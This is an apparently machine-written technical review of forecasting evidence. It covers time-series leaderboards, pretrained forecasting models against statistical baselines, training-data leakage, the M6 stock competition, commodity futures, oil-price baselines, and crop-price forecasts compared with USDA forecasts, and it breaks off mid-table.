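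The exact order of the leaders on GIFT-Eval's public ranking means little. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) examined the ranking as it stood on 7 September, when it had 128 entries. All of the top ten were automated pipelines that choose or combine several forecasters for each series, and nine declared no code that others could use to reproduce them. The ranking averages each entry's rank over the tasks. Because the tasks come from only 28 data sets, two entries must differ by about 6.8 places in average rank before a test can reliably separate them, but neighbors in the top ten typically differ by 0.9. After correction for multiple tests, none of the nine neighboring pairs differed significantly.

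An entry's rank also depended on the other entries. Adding three new entries that week reversed the order of three older ones, although nobody had rerun them. The length of the history given to a model also matters, and the leaderboard does not record it. Cutting it to 512 values raised the errors of TimesFM-2.5 and an earlier Toto model by 15%, more than the 12% spread between first and tenth place. When Sikder and Pillutla ranked entries by relative error instead, TimesFM-3 was statistically tied with the leading pipeline.

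### Gains over statistical methods

*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three pretrained models beat every statistical baseline listed in a snapshot of GIFT-Eval. But benchmarks of this size rarely include the combinations that did well in the M competitions. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compares TimesFM-3 with an equal-weighted average of Theta, automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA on 1,000 long monthly series from M4, with the official test period, and on 101 monthly US economic series. The figures are average MASE.

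| Data | TimesFM-3 | Statistical combination | Automatic ARIMA | Seasonal no-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4, last 24 months of history only | 1.046 | 1.096 | 1.175 | 1.306 |
| M4, last 48 months only | 0.961 | 0.955 | 1.019 | 1.306 |
| M4, full history | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.939 | 1.306 |
| US economic series, January 2025 to June 2026 | 0.607 | 0.556 | 0.540 | not listed |

With the full M4 histories, TimesFM-3 has a relative error of 0.71 against the seasonal no-change forecast, close to its GIFT-Eval result. The statistical combination, an average of three free methods, has the same relative error. A developer could therefore truthfully report a 29% improvement over the baseline for a model that does no better than this average. TimesFM-3 also had a worse OWA, the score M4 used, on these series (0.862) than the two leading M4 entries from 2018, FFORMA (0.831) and Smyl's hybrid (0.848).

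The pretrained model has its clearest advantage when the history is short. With 24 months of history, its error is 5% below the combination's and 11% below ARIMA's, although Ebrahim and colleagues did not test whether the differences are statistically significant. Two yearly cycles are too few for the statistical software to estimate a seasonal pattern. When the researchers simulated seasonal series of that length, the software almost always fell back on non-seasonal models.

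They simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes, at four lengths, and forecast twelve steps ahead. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and length. Every statistical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best method's in at least one case, so TimesFM-3 was the safer choice for a user who did not know what kind of series to expect. But on series from a seasonal ARIMA process with four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's, and even the seasonal no-change forecast was more accurate than TimesFM-3.

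The pretrained models did poorly on two of the simulated processes. On irregular sales, where about 70% of periods are zero, TimesFM-3 had a lower absolute error than the usual methods, but always forecasting zero gave a lower error still. Its probability forecasts were slightly worse than using the spread of past sales. On a growth curve that had levelled off near 200, it forecast a fall to 128 over 48 steps, and its MASE was 8.37, against 1.11 for the seasonal no-change forecast. The researchers could not establish why.

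Pretrained models gain more when they have plenty of history or when extra information matters. On hourly Texas electricity prices over 29 months, staff at the outside firm Macrocosm found that both t0 models had a mean absolute error 38% lower than a baseline built on earlier prices. Meyer, Sole and colleagues also ran t0-alpha with and without extra inputs. Forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output cut its loss on German electricity prices by 51%. Promotions, holidays and opening days cut its loss on Rossmann's daily sales by 43%. On Walmart's M5 data, prices and events changed the loss by less than 2%, which fits Kolassa's point that Walmart runs few promotions. But extra inputs made forecasts worse on 11 of the 30 tasks where their future values were available.

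### Test data in the training collection

Developers build training collections from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 data sets through the papers on 22 pretrained models. Only 6% of the data sets had never been used to train any model. Australian electricity demand, for example, was training data for two models and supposedly unseen test data for two others. Overlaps are hard to spot because archives rename and rescale data sets.

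Some of these models were trained on competition data. The developers of t0-alpha say its training data overlap with M5, with the Favorita sales data from Kaggle and with FRED-MD, a standard database of US economic series. On such tasks, fev-bench replaces the model's score with that of an older model. The original Chronos was trained on the M4 monthly series up to the start of the official test period. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) cautions that Chronos-2 was trained on part of GIFT-Eval's training data, so its results on some data sets are not strictly for unseen series. Training on a series' past undermines the claim that a model can forecast unseen series, though it does not reveal the test values and ordinary forecasting methods do it too.

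Leakage can also be indirect, when the training data include other series that moved with the test series over the same period. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues trained a small transformer with and without such series, and the error changed by about 12% on average.

Experiments differ on how much overlap inflates scores. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) compared Moirai with a version retrained without the overlapping data. The original did better on most of the affected data sets, and its advantage grew with the horizon. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) found little effect on daily rainfall. It compared 299 stretches of records, matched value by value to Chronos's training files, with 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not in those files. Chronos was no more accurate on the records from its training files. After adjusting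 for how hard each group was to forecast, the paper estimated that any advantage was at most about 5% to 6% of the model's loss.

A second experiment suggests why the effect was small. Yang and colleagues continued training six models on data in which they had planted copies of series. Five of the models forecast a planted series measurably better than an unseen one only after 8 to 80 exposures, and the sixth never did. Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of the rainfall records about once. Series that developers sample more often could have a larger effect.

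TIME provides another check because it uses data sets from outside the public training collections. TimesFM-3's relative point error on TIME is 0.640, slightly lower than on GIFT-Eval, so direct overlap between training and test data is unlikely to explain most of its lead over the seasonal no-change forecast. However, the TIME data run from 2020 to 2025, so indirect leakage remains possible.

Testing on simulated series ensures that the test values were not copied into a model's training data, but TimesFM-3 was also trained on simulated series, perhaps from similar processes. The safest evidence comes from outcomes later than the training data. TimesFM-3's documented real training data end in November 2023, and the economic series in the table cover 2025 and 2026. ARIMA had the lowest average error on those series, although the difference from TimesFM-3 was not significant. TimesFM-3 did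 badly on a few series, such as short-term interest rates, because it extended the cuts of 2024 much too far. These results cover a single 18-month period in one economy, so they are weak evidence against pretrained models in general. Later data can also be easier or harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to overlap with the training data, as Yang and colleagues found with rainfall after 2024. TS-Arena, the live leaderboard, collects forecasts before the outcomes exist and tests every model on the same period.

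### Training only on data available at the time

Waiting for new outcomes is slow, especially for economic data. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) avoided the wait in *MACROCAST* by retraining a model for each past date, which is practical because the model has only about one million parameters. They first trained it for about a day on one graphics processor, using about ten million simulated series. Then, for each month from August 1999 on, they fitted standard economic models to the FRED-MD figures as published that month, simulated new data from those models, added reshuffled blocks of the published figures, and trained MACROCAST on the result for nine minutes. Each month's model therefore never received later values or revisions.

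They forecast 123 US series up to twelve months ahead through December 2024, leaving out the first half of 2020. They scored the forecasts against the figures published six months after each target date. The table gives RMSE relative to an AR(1) baseline, which regresses each series on its previous value. The Bayesian vector autoregression forecasts many economic series jointly.

| Model and series | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
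|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST, median series | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2, median series | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression, median series | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| MACROCAST, payroll employment | 0.747 | 0.851 | 0.849 | 0.900 |
| MACROCAST, industrial production | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.992 | 1.002 |

MACROCAST beat the baseline on 86% of the series at one month, but the gain for the typical series was only 3%, and it fell to half a percent at twelve months. Payroll employment was the exception, with a 25% gain at one month. Chronos-2, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as MACROCAST, did only about as well on the typical series, even though its training data may include the test years.

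A little hindsight remains in MACROCAST because its list of excluded series and its rule for removing trends come from a 2016 study of revised data. The researchers regard this as standard practice, and it is unlikely to matter much.

### Series unlike the training data

In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) doubt that pretraining works as well for time series as for text and images, because time series are so diverse. They found that pretrained models' accuracy on new series depended heavily on which domains the training data covered. Even after further training on the target series, the much larger pretrained models did not consistently forecast unseen real data much better than small models built for the task.

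Their study predates TimesFM-3 and t0, and the TIME results suggest that newer models transfer better across the domains that benchmarks cover. The economic results are more consistent with the doubt, and economic and financial series are a small part of most training collections. Further training on economic data may not help either. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which further training on a short sample of US economic data made Chronos-2 less accurate on most series and horizons.

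## Stock and fund returns: the M6 competition

Stock prices are harder to forecast than shop sales, because anyone who can predict a price will trade on the prediction and so change the price. Over the twelve rounds of M6, fewer than a quarter of the teams forecast better than a rule that treated every asset alike, and the best team beat that rule by only about 2%. Teams also submitted investment portfolios, whose results varied widely, and chance could explain most of the variation.

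### The efficient market hypothesis

If a model correctly predicts from public data that a $100 share will be worth $110 next week, people using the model will buy the share and push its price up until little of the predicted gain remains. The efficient market hypothesis generalises this argument. It holds that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can use that information to beat the market consistently. The economist Eugene Fama distinguished three forms of the hypothesis in 1970. In the weak form, prices reflect all the information in past prices. In the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information, including company accounts and news. In the strong form, they also reflect private information, so even insiders could not profit. The same reasoning applies to commodity futures and to prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events.

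The efficient market hypothesis is compatible with some kinds of forecast. Risky assets may earn more on average because investors want compensation for the risk, so a model that predicts higher returns for stocks than for short-term government bonds is not evidence of an inefficient market. Forecasters can also predict how much a price will move without knowing the direction, since turbulent weeks tend to come in clusters. And prices cannot reflect all information perfectly, because then nobody would have a reason to pay for research.

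Professional fund managers rarely beat the market for long. Vilar (2024), in *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend*, cites figures showing that fewer than 10% of actively managed US share funds beat their benchmarks over the 20 years to 2022. Among 2,132 funds, fewer than 1% stayed in the top half for five consecutive years, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Fees explain some of the poor performance, but M6 had no fees.

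### Forecasts, portfolios and scores

The 50 stocks came from the S&P 500 and roughly matched its mix of industries. The 50 exchange-traded funds covered national share markets, industries, bonds and precious metals. Teams could use any data they liked. Before each round, they gave five probabilities for each asset: the chance that its return would fall in the bottom fifth of the 100 returns, in the next fifth, and so on up to the top fifth.

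The ranked probability score (RPS) measures the accuracy of such a forecast. Write F(j) for the forecast probability that the asset lands in group j or lower, where group 1 is the bottom fifth. Q(j) is 1 if it did land there and 0 if it did not. Then

RPS = (1/5) · Σ (Q(j) − F(j))², with j running from 1 to 5

Suppose a team gives an asset probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30%, from the bottom fifth to the top. The values of F are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. If the asset lands in the top fifth, Q is 0 for the first four groups and 1 for the last, and the score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0)/5 = 0.14. If it lands in the group just below, the score is 0.06, and if it lands in the bottom fifth, the score is 0.38. Lower scores are better, and a near miss adds less to the score than a bad one.

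The baseline forecast gave every group a probability of 20%. It scores 0.24 for an asset in the top or bottom group, 0.12 for one in the second or fourth group, and 0.08 for one in the middle group. Twenty assets land in each group every round, so the baseline's average is always 0.16. Confident guessing is much worse. Vilar calculates that picking one group at random for each asset, and giving it a probability of 100%, scores 0.32 on average.

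For the portfolio, teams chose how much to invest in each asset. They could also sell an asset short, which means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back more cheaply. The organisers scored portfolios with a version of the information ratio:

IR = sum of daily returns ÷ standard deviation of daily returns

A portfolio that gains 5% scores 10 if its daily standard deviation is 0.5%, and 5 if its daily standard deviation is 1%. The more familiar Sharpe ratio is nearly the same measure on an annual scale, and is about a fifteenth as large for M6 portfolios. The baseline portfolio held equal amounts of all 100 assets.

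### How many teams beat the baselines

Only the 163 of 226 teams that entered in the first round counted in the final rankings. Makridakis and colleagues report most of the results below. The figure for the best portfolio score comes from *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024).

| | Forecasts (RPS, lower is better) | Portfolios (IR, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
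| Baseline | 0.160 | 0.45 |
| Best team | 0.1565 | 32.9 |
| Median team | 0.162 | −1.5 |
| Average team | 0.179 | −3.1 |
| Teams that beat the baseline overall | 38 (23.3%) | 47 (28.8%) |
| Teams that beat it in all twelve rounds | 3 | 0 |

Only 11 of the 163 teams (6.7%) beat both baselines. Some of the others had stopped updating their submissions. A team that skipped a round kept its previous submission, and 39 teams submitted only once. Others copied a baseline. Even without the 25 teams that copied the baseline forecast, only 28% of the remaining teams beat it.

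The best forecaster's error was 0.978 times the baseline's, whereas the M5 winner's was 0.78 times that of exponential smoothing. The M6 gain was small but probably not luck. Three of the 163 teams beat the baseline twelve rounds in a row. If each round were a coin toss, a team would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing this, so three such teams would be very surprising.

The other forecasts scored poorly mainly because they were overconfident. Even for the 38 successful teams, outcomes they rated more than 30% likely happened less often than they expected. The simple average of all 138 original forecasts, which moderates extreme probabilities, beat the baseline even though most of the teams did not.

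### What the best forecasters used

Dan Weitzenfeld of JP Morgan won the forecasting prize, according to the Institute For the Future's *M6 Conference* page. RePEc's contents list for the journal's special issue on M6 describes Weitzenfeld's method as a Bayesian dynamic factor model, which explains the returns of many assets by a few shared influences. Weitzenfeld's version also allowed the size of the movements to vary. Joseph de Vilmarest and Nicklas Werge, who came fifth, used a method that adapts to changes in volatility.

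Filip Staněk, an economist in Prague, came fourth in forecasting with a machine-learning model. *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (2024) explains that, unlike a model trained by ordinary cross-learning, it had a separate set of parameters for each asset. Staněk also came sixth for investment and won the combined ranking. Among the top fifth of forecasters, Makridakis and colleagues count 14 teams that used machine learning, 12 that used time-series methods and 3 that relied on judgment.

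Vilar came eighth for forecasting, with a score of 0.1573, using little more than averages. The method counted how often stocks and funds, as two groups, had recently landed in each fifth of the return rankings, and how often each asset had done so over shorter and longer periods, then averaged the two sets of frequencies. This is also a simple baseline, and a better one than equal probabilities. The winner's score was only 0.5% lower, so the more complex models added very little.

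These averages work because some assets move more than others. Suppose a volatile stock lands in the top fifth 30% of the time, in the bottom fifth 30% of the time, and in each middle group 13.3% of the time. A forecast with those probabilities scores 0.182 on average, against 0.187 for equal probabilities. This 2.4% gain is about as large as the winner's, but the forecast does not indicate whether the stock will do better or worse than the others. Vilar concludes that most of the forecasting gains were useless to an investor. The gains are also compatible with the efficient market hypothesis, which does not rule out predicting volatility.

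### Forecast accuracy and returns

Among the 138 teams with original forecasts, forecast scores and portfolio scores had almost no correlation (0.04). Many teams treated the two tasks separately, which the separate prizes encouraged. Makridakis and colleagues found that only 39 of the 163 teams invested closely in line with their forecasts, while 16 tended to bet against them.

The organisers nevertheless argue that accurate forecasts are valuable if investors manage risk properly. To test this, they built a model of how the assets' prices move together and used it to turn each team's forecasts into a new portfolio. For the ten best forecasters, the average IR rose from 0.23 to 0.87. They also sorted all submissions into fifths by how well the forecasts had matched the actual returns. In the best fifth, the median IR rose from 2.5 to 3.3, but in the worst it fell from −1.4 to −3.2.

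Both comparisons group teams by results that nobody knew when the teams invested. The median IR, averaged over the five groups, fell from 0.30 for the original portfolios to 0.12 for the new ones. So a team that did not already know its forecasts were good would have had no reason to expect a gain.

### Skill or luck

The best portfolios earned about 30% in a year when the baseline earned 0.5%. Makridakis and colleagues interpret the results as support for the efficient market hypothesis for the great majority of teams but not for the top performers. They caution that one year is too short to settle the matter and that luck may have played a part. A few big winners among 163 teams are weak evidence of skill.

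Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether the teams' Sharpe ratios differed by more than chance would produce. In simulations with 163 equally good teams and one year of data, a standard test for comparing many portfolios wrongly reported a difference every time. Staněk set a new threshold by recomputing the test statistic 1,000 times, each time choosing at random, for each team and round, whether to swap purchases and short sales. This removed any real skill from the portfolios. The new threshold reduced false alarms to about the intended rate. On the real portfolios, the corrected test gave a p-value of 0.926, so the results are compatible with every team having the same expected Sharpe ratio.

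In a second check, Staněk simulated teams that chose assets at random, using the actual returns from the competition. The standard deviation of their IR scores was 13.2, compared with 9.4 for the real teams. The cutoff for the top 1% was 29.8 for the simulated teams and 26.2 for the real ones.

These results do not rule out that some teams had skill. Staněk measured how often the corrected test raises a false alarm, but not how often it would detect a skilled team. A further simulation suggests that skilled teams would be hard to detect. In it, a team with enough foresight to expect almost double the market's risk-adjusted return finished in the top ten only 15% of the time.

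Schneider and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They rejected the hypothesis that every team's alpha, its average return after allowing for movements in the S&P 500, was zero (p < 0.0001). But only five teams had alphas that were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than the eight expected by chance, and four of the five were negative. The joint test is also unreliable when portfolios are duplicated, and at least 15 of the 163 it covered were identical. Staněk merged the copies for this reason. The joint result is therefore poor evidence that any team could beat the market.

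Schneider and colleagues also tested a strategy of investing in past winners. Putting $100 into the previous month's ten best teams, and switching every month, left $87.46 at the end. The same strategy with the ten worst teams left $106.95. Eleven months are too few to recommend investing in the worst teams, but there is no sign that good results lasted.

### Playing for rank

A competition for the top places rewards extreme results, even if the strategy behind them loses money on average. In M6, about three-quarters of the typical portfolio consisted of ordinary purchases, so most teams' returns rose and fell together. The returns of a team that held more short positions moved differently from the rest, which raised its chances of finishing first and of finishing last.

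Staněk worked out a strategy that maximises the chance of first place. It starts with mostly short positions, then copies the typical portfolio if the team is ahead, so that rivals cannot easily overtake the team, or bets against the crowd if the team is far behind. In simulations that resampled the real M6 returns and portfolios, this strategy won 5.9% of the time, against 0.6% for an ordinary entry. In a simulated market with normal long-run returns, its expected IR was −6.8, against 3.0 for a random portfolio.

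The actual rankings fit this account. Teams with an above-median share of ordinary purchases took only one of the 25 top-five places for investment across the four quarters and the whole year. The published version of Staněk's paper (2025) reports that teams with more short positions were over eight times as likely to reach a top rank. This doesn't show that they were all playing for rank, but some winners said they were. Miguel Pérez Michaus, who came second in the combined ranking, adjusted portfolio risk according to the leaderboard. The winner of the fourth-quarter forecasting prize, who competed as Shrish, submitted the baseline forecast in the last month to protect a lead.

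### Methods tested after the competition

*Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6* (Huang, Newton and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that chooses portfolio weights without first forecasting returns. On the M6 data it earned 9.5% with an information ratio (IR) of 5.0, compared with an average IR of −3.4 for the teams and 0.45 for the baseline. Sixteen teams scored above 6.4 in the live competition, when they could not know the outcome. In Staněk's simulation, more than a third of random portfolios also scored above 5.0. The result is therefore weak evidence for the method, even if the researchers designed it without hindsight.

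In Vilar's tests on earlier years, a version of the strategy that buys selected stocks and sells funds short had a higher IR than the baseline over periods of up to 192 weeks. But the organisers chose the stocks in late 2021 from companies then in the S&P 500, so the sample left out companies that had collapsed or dropped out of the index before then. This probably makes any strategy that buys the stocks and shorts the funds look better than it would have been. In the live competition, Vilar's portfolios scored 1.3 and came 36th.

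Makridakis and colleagues suggest that future competitions could collect the teams' code instead of their forecasts. The organisers could then run every method over many more periods, which would help separate skill from luck.

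## Commodity prices

Commodities such as oil, wheat and copper trade on open markets, so their prices should be about as hard to forecast as the share prices in M6. Forecasters have one extra source of information, the prices traders set for delivery months ahead. Several studies have reported models that beat the no-change forecast of oil or crop prices. When researchers re-tested the oil models against a stronger version of that forecast, most of the short-term gains disappeared. Pretrained models have beaten the no-change forecast of crop prices by a few percent.

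### Futures prices as a baseline

A futures contract fixes a price today for delivery on a later date, while the spot price is the price for delivery now. If oil costs $80 a barrel and the contract for delivery in a year trades at $72, the no-change forecast for next year is $80 and the futures forecast is $72. Anyone can look up the futures price, so a model for a commodity with an active futures market should beat both forecasts.

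Storage links spot and futures prices. If the futures price exceeds the spot price by more than the cost of storage and borrowing, a trader can buy the commodity, store it and sell the contract for a guaranteed profit. While stocks are ample, this trade keeps the futures price close to the spot price plus those costs, so the futures forecast differs little from a no-change forecast. When stocks run low, buyers pay extra to have the commodity now, and nobody can bring next year's supply forward. The spot price then rises above the futures price, a situation traders call backwardation. A large gap suggests that traders expect the shortage to ease.

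A futures price is not purely a forecast, however. Haag, Hottman and Tinkham (2026), in *Revisiting the Forecasting Potential of Futures Prices*, point out that many people trade futures to protect themselves against price changes rather than to bet on them. Contracts for distant dates may also trade too little to reflect all the available information.

### Futures forecasts for twelve commodities

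Haag and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tested futures on monthly data starting in 2005. They covered two kinds of crude oil (Brent and WTI), natural gas, gasoline, corn, soybeans, wheat and five industrial metals. The horizons were three, six and twelve months, with eight months in place of twelve for the crops. Besides the no-change forecast, they used two other simple rules. If p(T) is the latest price and h the horizon, these are

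momentum forecast = p(T) · [p(T) ÷ p(T−h)]

mean-reversion forecast = p(T) · [p(T) ÷ p(T−h)]^β

where β is a negative number estimated from the data. If oil has risen from $80 to $100 over the past year, the momentum forecast for next year is $125. With the β of −0.16 that they estimated for Brent, the mean-reversion forecast is about $96.

They grouped the results by how far the futures price was from the spot price on the forecast date and left out months when the two were within 5% of each other. The table gives the median relative RMSE of futures across commodities and horizons.

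| Futures compared with | Futures at least 15% below spot | 5% to 15% below | 5% to 15% above | At least 15% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change forecast | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Momentum forecast | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Mean-reversion forecast | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Futures had an error 26% to 30% lower than the no-change forecast when the gap was large, but only 3% to 4% lower when it was moderate. Forecasters know the size of the gap when they make the forecast, so they can use this result. Momentum did worst in every group. The mean-reversion rule came closest to futures, but a little leakage helped it. Haag and colleagues estimated β from the whole sample, including the prices they were forecasting, and acknowledge that this gave the rule an advantage.

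Results vary widely between commodities, which the medians do not show. For Brent a year ahead, the relative error of futures against no change was 0.41 when futures were far below the spot price and 0.99 when they were moderately below it. For wheat three months ahead, futures did worse than no change in all four groups, with a relative error as high as 2.47. Metals are easy to store, so their futures prices rarely move far from the spot price. The comparison includes only one figure for copper, 0.93 a year ahead, and two for nickel, 1.20 and 1.23.

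The results for large gaps probably come from a few episodes, because large gaps tend to occur in crises, and crude oil and gasoline prices move together. Haag and colleagues do not report significance tests for the relative errors. The pattern is still plausible because the theory of storage predicts it.

Futures can beat the no-change forecast and still be biased. To test for bias, Haag and colleagues regressed the actual percentage change in the spot price on the change implied by futures. Unbiased futures would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. They rejected unbiasedness at the 10% level in 15 of 21 cases for energy and crops. Wheat's slope at three months was 0.22, so when futures implied a 10% rise, the price rose by only about 2% on average. Every method also does badly when futures and spot prices are far apart. For each ten percentage points of gap between the Brent futures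 and spot prices, the error a year ahead rose by about 8 percentage points for futures and 21 for the no-change forecast.

### Average prices and end-of-month prices

Economists usually forecast the monthly average price of oil, adjusted for inflation, which they call the real price. For many years, these studies used last month's average as the baseline forecast. If oil rises steadily from $70 to $80 during a month, its average is $75. But if daily prices follow a random walk, the best forecast of next month's average is the last price, $80. A model that forecasts $79 will look much better than the $75 baseline even if it has no ability to predict how prices will change after the month ends.

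Suppose a month has n trading days and daily price changes are independent, each with variance s². The price change over a whole month then has variance V = n·s². P is the last price of the month just ended, A is that month's average price, and A′ is next month's average.

1. The gap between next month's average and the last price comes only from next month's changes. The change on the first day affects all n prices in the average, and the change on the last day affects only one. The variance of A′ − P is therefore s²·(n² + … + 2² + 1²)/n², which is about V/3.
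2. The gap between the last price and last month's average comes only from last month's changes. By the same reasoning, the variance of P − A is also about V/3.
3. The old baseline's error, A′ − A, is the sum of these two gaps. They depend on different days and are independent, so their variances add up to about 2V/3.

Carrying forward the average therefore gives about twice the squared error of carrying forward the last daily price. With 21 trading days, the squared errors are 0.667V and 0.358V, so using the last price lowers squared error by 46% and RMSE by 27%. A model that uses recent daily prices can beat the average-price baseline by this much without any forecasting skill.

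A model given only monthly averages can also falsely appear to beat a simple baseline. When the price rises during a month, the month's average is below its last price, so the next average tends to be higher. For a random walk, the correlation between one change in the monthly average and the next is 0.25. Adding a quarter of the latest change to the latest average lowers the squared error by about 6%, even though daily price changes are unpredictable.

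The advantage of the last price shrinks with the horizon because both baselines miss all the changes in the months between.

| Month forecast | Squared error of last average | Squared error of last daily price | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next month | 0.67V | 0.33V | 50% |
| Third month | 2.67V | 2.33V | 13% |
| Sixth month | 5.67V | 5.33V | 6% |
| Twelfth month | 11.67V | 11.33V | 3% |

### Re-testing the oil forecasts

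In *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, Baumeister and Kilian (2011) made an influential claim that oil prices are predictable. They compiled the data that forecasters would have had at each date from 1991 to 2010, before later revisions. Their models beat the no-change forecast at horizons of up to a year and cut the squared error by as much as 25% one month ahead. If daily oil prices are close to a random walk, using the last daily price as the forecast would have cut the error by more.

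Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020), in the Bank of Canada paper *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, proposed the month's last daily price as the baseline. They calculated a theoretical reduction in squared error of up to 45%, close to the figure derived above, and showed that this closing price also forecast actual oil prices better than the monthly average did. Existing models also improved when estimated with closing prices. However, they found that only forecasts from futures prices significantly beat the new baseline, and only at horizons longer than six months.

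Later studies applied the same test to more of the published forecasts. *Forecasts of the real price of oil revisited* (Ellwanger and Snudden, 2023) found that one month ahead, the end-of-month price beat every existing forecast that had beaten the average-price baseline. *A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil* (Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden, 2025) replicated Baumeister and Kilian's study and found no consistently significant gains from models at short horizons. Futures again did better, but only at longer horizons.

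Bank of Canada research also re-tested a set of 2022 vector autoregressions for the price of oil. The models did not significantly beat the end-of-month price at horizons under a year. The choice of baseline affected the Diebold-Mariano test for forecasts as far as 18 months ahead. The two baselines have almost the same error by then, but a small difference can still change the test's result if it is consistent.

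These re-tests share authors, and Snudden worked on all the named studies, but anyone with daily prices can check the theoretical argument. The same group has also published evidence in favor of models. Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2026) built models of the monthly average that include information from daily prices, and in some cases these nearly halved the error of existing models. Much of that improvement would be expected from using the latest daily price. They also report, for the first time, that models can beat the end-of-month price at short horizons, which is better evidence that oil prices are partly predictable.

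### Seventeen methods on four crops

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting*, tested whether pretrained models can forecast the monthly prices that US farmers received for corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton, using data from 1997 to 2025. They compared 17 methods: six traditional ones (including the no-change and seasonal no-change forecasts), two tree-based ones, four neural networks trained from scratch and five pretrained models. Each method received only the past prices of the crop it was forecasting.

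For each crop, Wang and Zhang forecast twelve months ahead from 16 successive starting dates, for 64 tests in total. Each year they re-estimated the trained methods on a growing history of at least ten years, chose settings on the next two years and tested on the year after that. The table gives each selected method's mean absolute error divided by that of the no-change forecast.

| Method | Corn | Soybeans | Wheat | Cotton | Overall |
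|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-MoE (pretrained) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Chronos (pretrained) | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| TimesFM 2.5 (pretrained) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| Moirai-2 (pretrained) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| LSTM (neural network trained from scratch) | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.15 |
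| Exponential smoothing | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| Seasonal no-change | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.24 | 0.93 | 1.26 |

All five pretrained models beat the no-change forecast for crop prices overall. Time-MoE, which activates only some of its parameters for each input, had an error 11% lower than the no-change forecast, and the other four had errors 3% to 5% lower. The no-change forecast came sixth, ahead of the eleven remaining methods. Wang and Zhang conclude that the old belief in simple methods no longer holds, but these results support that conclusion only for the pretrained models.

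The overall figures average errors in dollars per bushel and dollars per pound, so soybeans, which have the largest errors, count most and cotton hardly counts. Weighting the crops equally, with a geometric mean of the relative errors, reduces Time-MoE's gain to 9% and Chronos's to less than 1%. The other three models gain 2% to 4%.

Wang and Zhang ran Diebold-Mariano tests between each pretrained model and each of the other 12 methods. The pretrained models won 59 of the 60 comparisons, 49 of them significantly at the 5% level. None of the significant wins was against the no-change forecast, which only Time-MoE and Chronos-2 beat at the 10% level. Counting wins against Prophet or the seasonal no-change forecast, which did much worse than no change, makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The forecasts are also far from independent, since a shock to grain markets affects several crops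 and most of the twelve months at once.

The baseline may also have been weaker than necessary, for the same reason as in the oil studies. The monthly price that farmers receive is an average over that month's sales. If daily crop prices were a random walk, a forecast from the last daily price would have an RMSE about 3% lower over the twelve months than one from the last monthly average. The pretrained models' RMSE was between 1% and 8% below that of the no-change forecast, so their smaller gains were about the size of this difference. Wang and Zhang did not test a baseline that used the last daily price.

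The four neural networks trained from scratch had errors 15% to 63% higher than the no-change forecast. Each had at least 50,000 parameters but learned from only about 120 to 250 monthly prices for one crop. The same shortage of data hurt neural networks on the M3 series. The networks also had very little training. Wang and Zhang limited N-BEATS, which had beaten every M4 entry, to 30 training steps and a much smaller design to keep it from memorising the data. Their results therefore don't show how well N-BEATS could do if trained on many commodities at once.

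### The comparison with the Department of Agriculture

The paper's most striking claim is that pretrained models beat forecasts from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The USDA forecasts the average price over a crop's marketing year, the twelve months after harvest begins. Payments to farmers under some federal programs depend on that average. The forecast has two steps:

monthly forecast = futures price + average past gap between farm price and futures price

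yearly forecast = Σ (monthly forecast × that month's usual share of the year's sales)

If corn futures trade at $4.40 a bushel and farmers have typically received 20 cents less than futures in November, the November forecast is $4.20. The months from September to November get heavy weight because farmers sell about 45% of the corn crop then. Wang and Zhang combined their models' monthly forecasts with the same weights. They compared the methods over seven marketing years from 2017 to 2024, leaving out 2020 because of the pandemic. The table gives each method's mean absolute error divided by the USDA's.

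| Method | Wheat | Corn | Soybeans | Cotton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-MoE | 0.45 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 2.15 |
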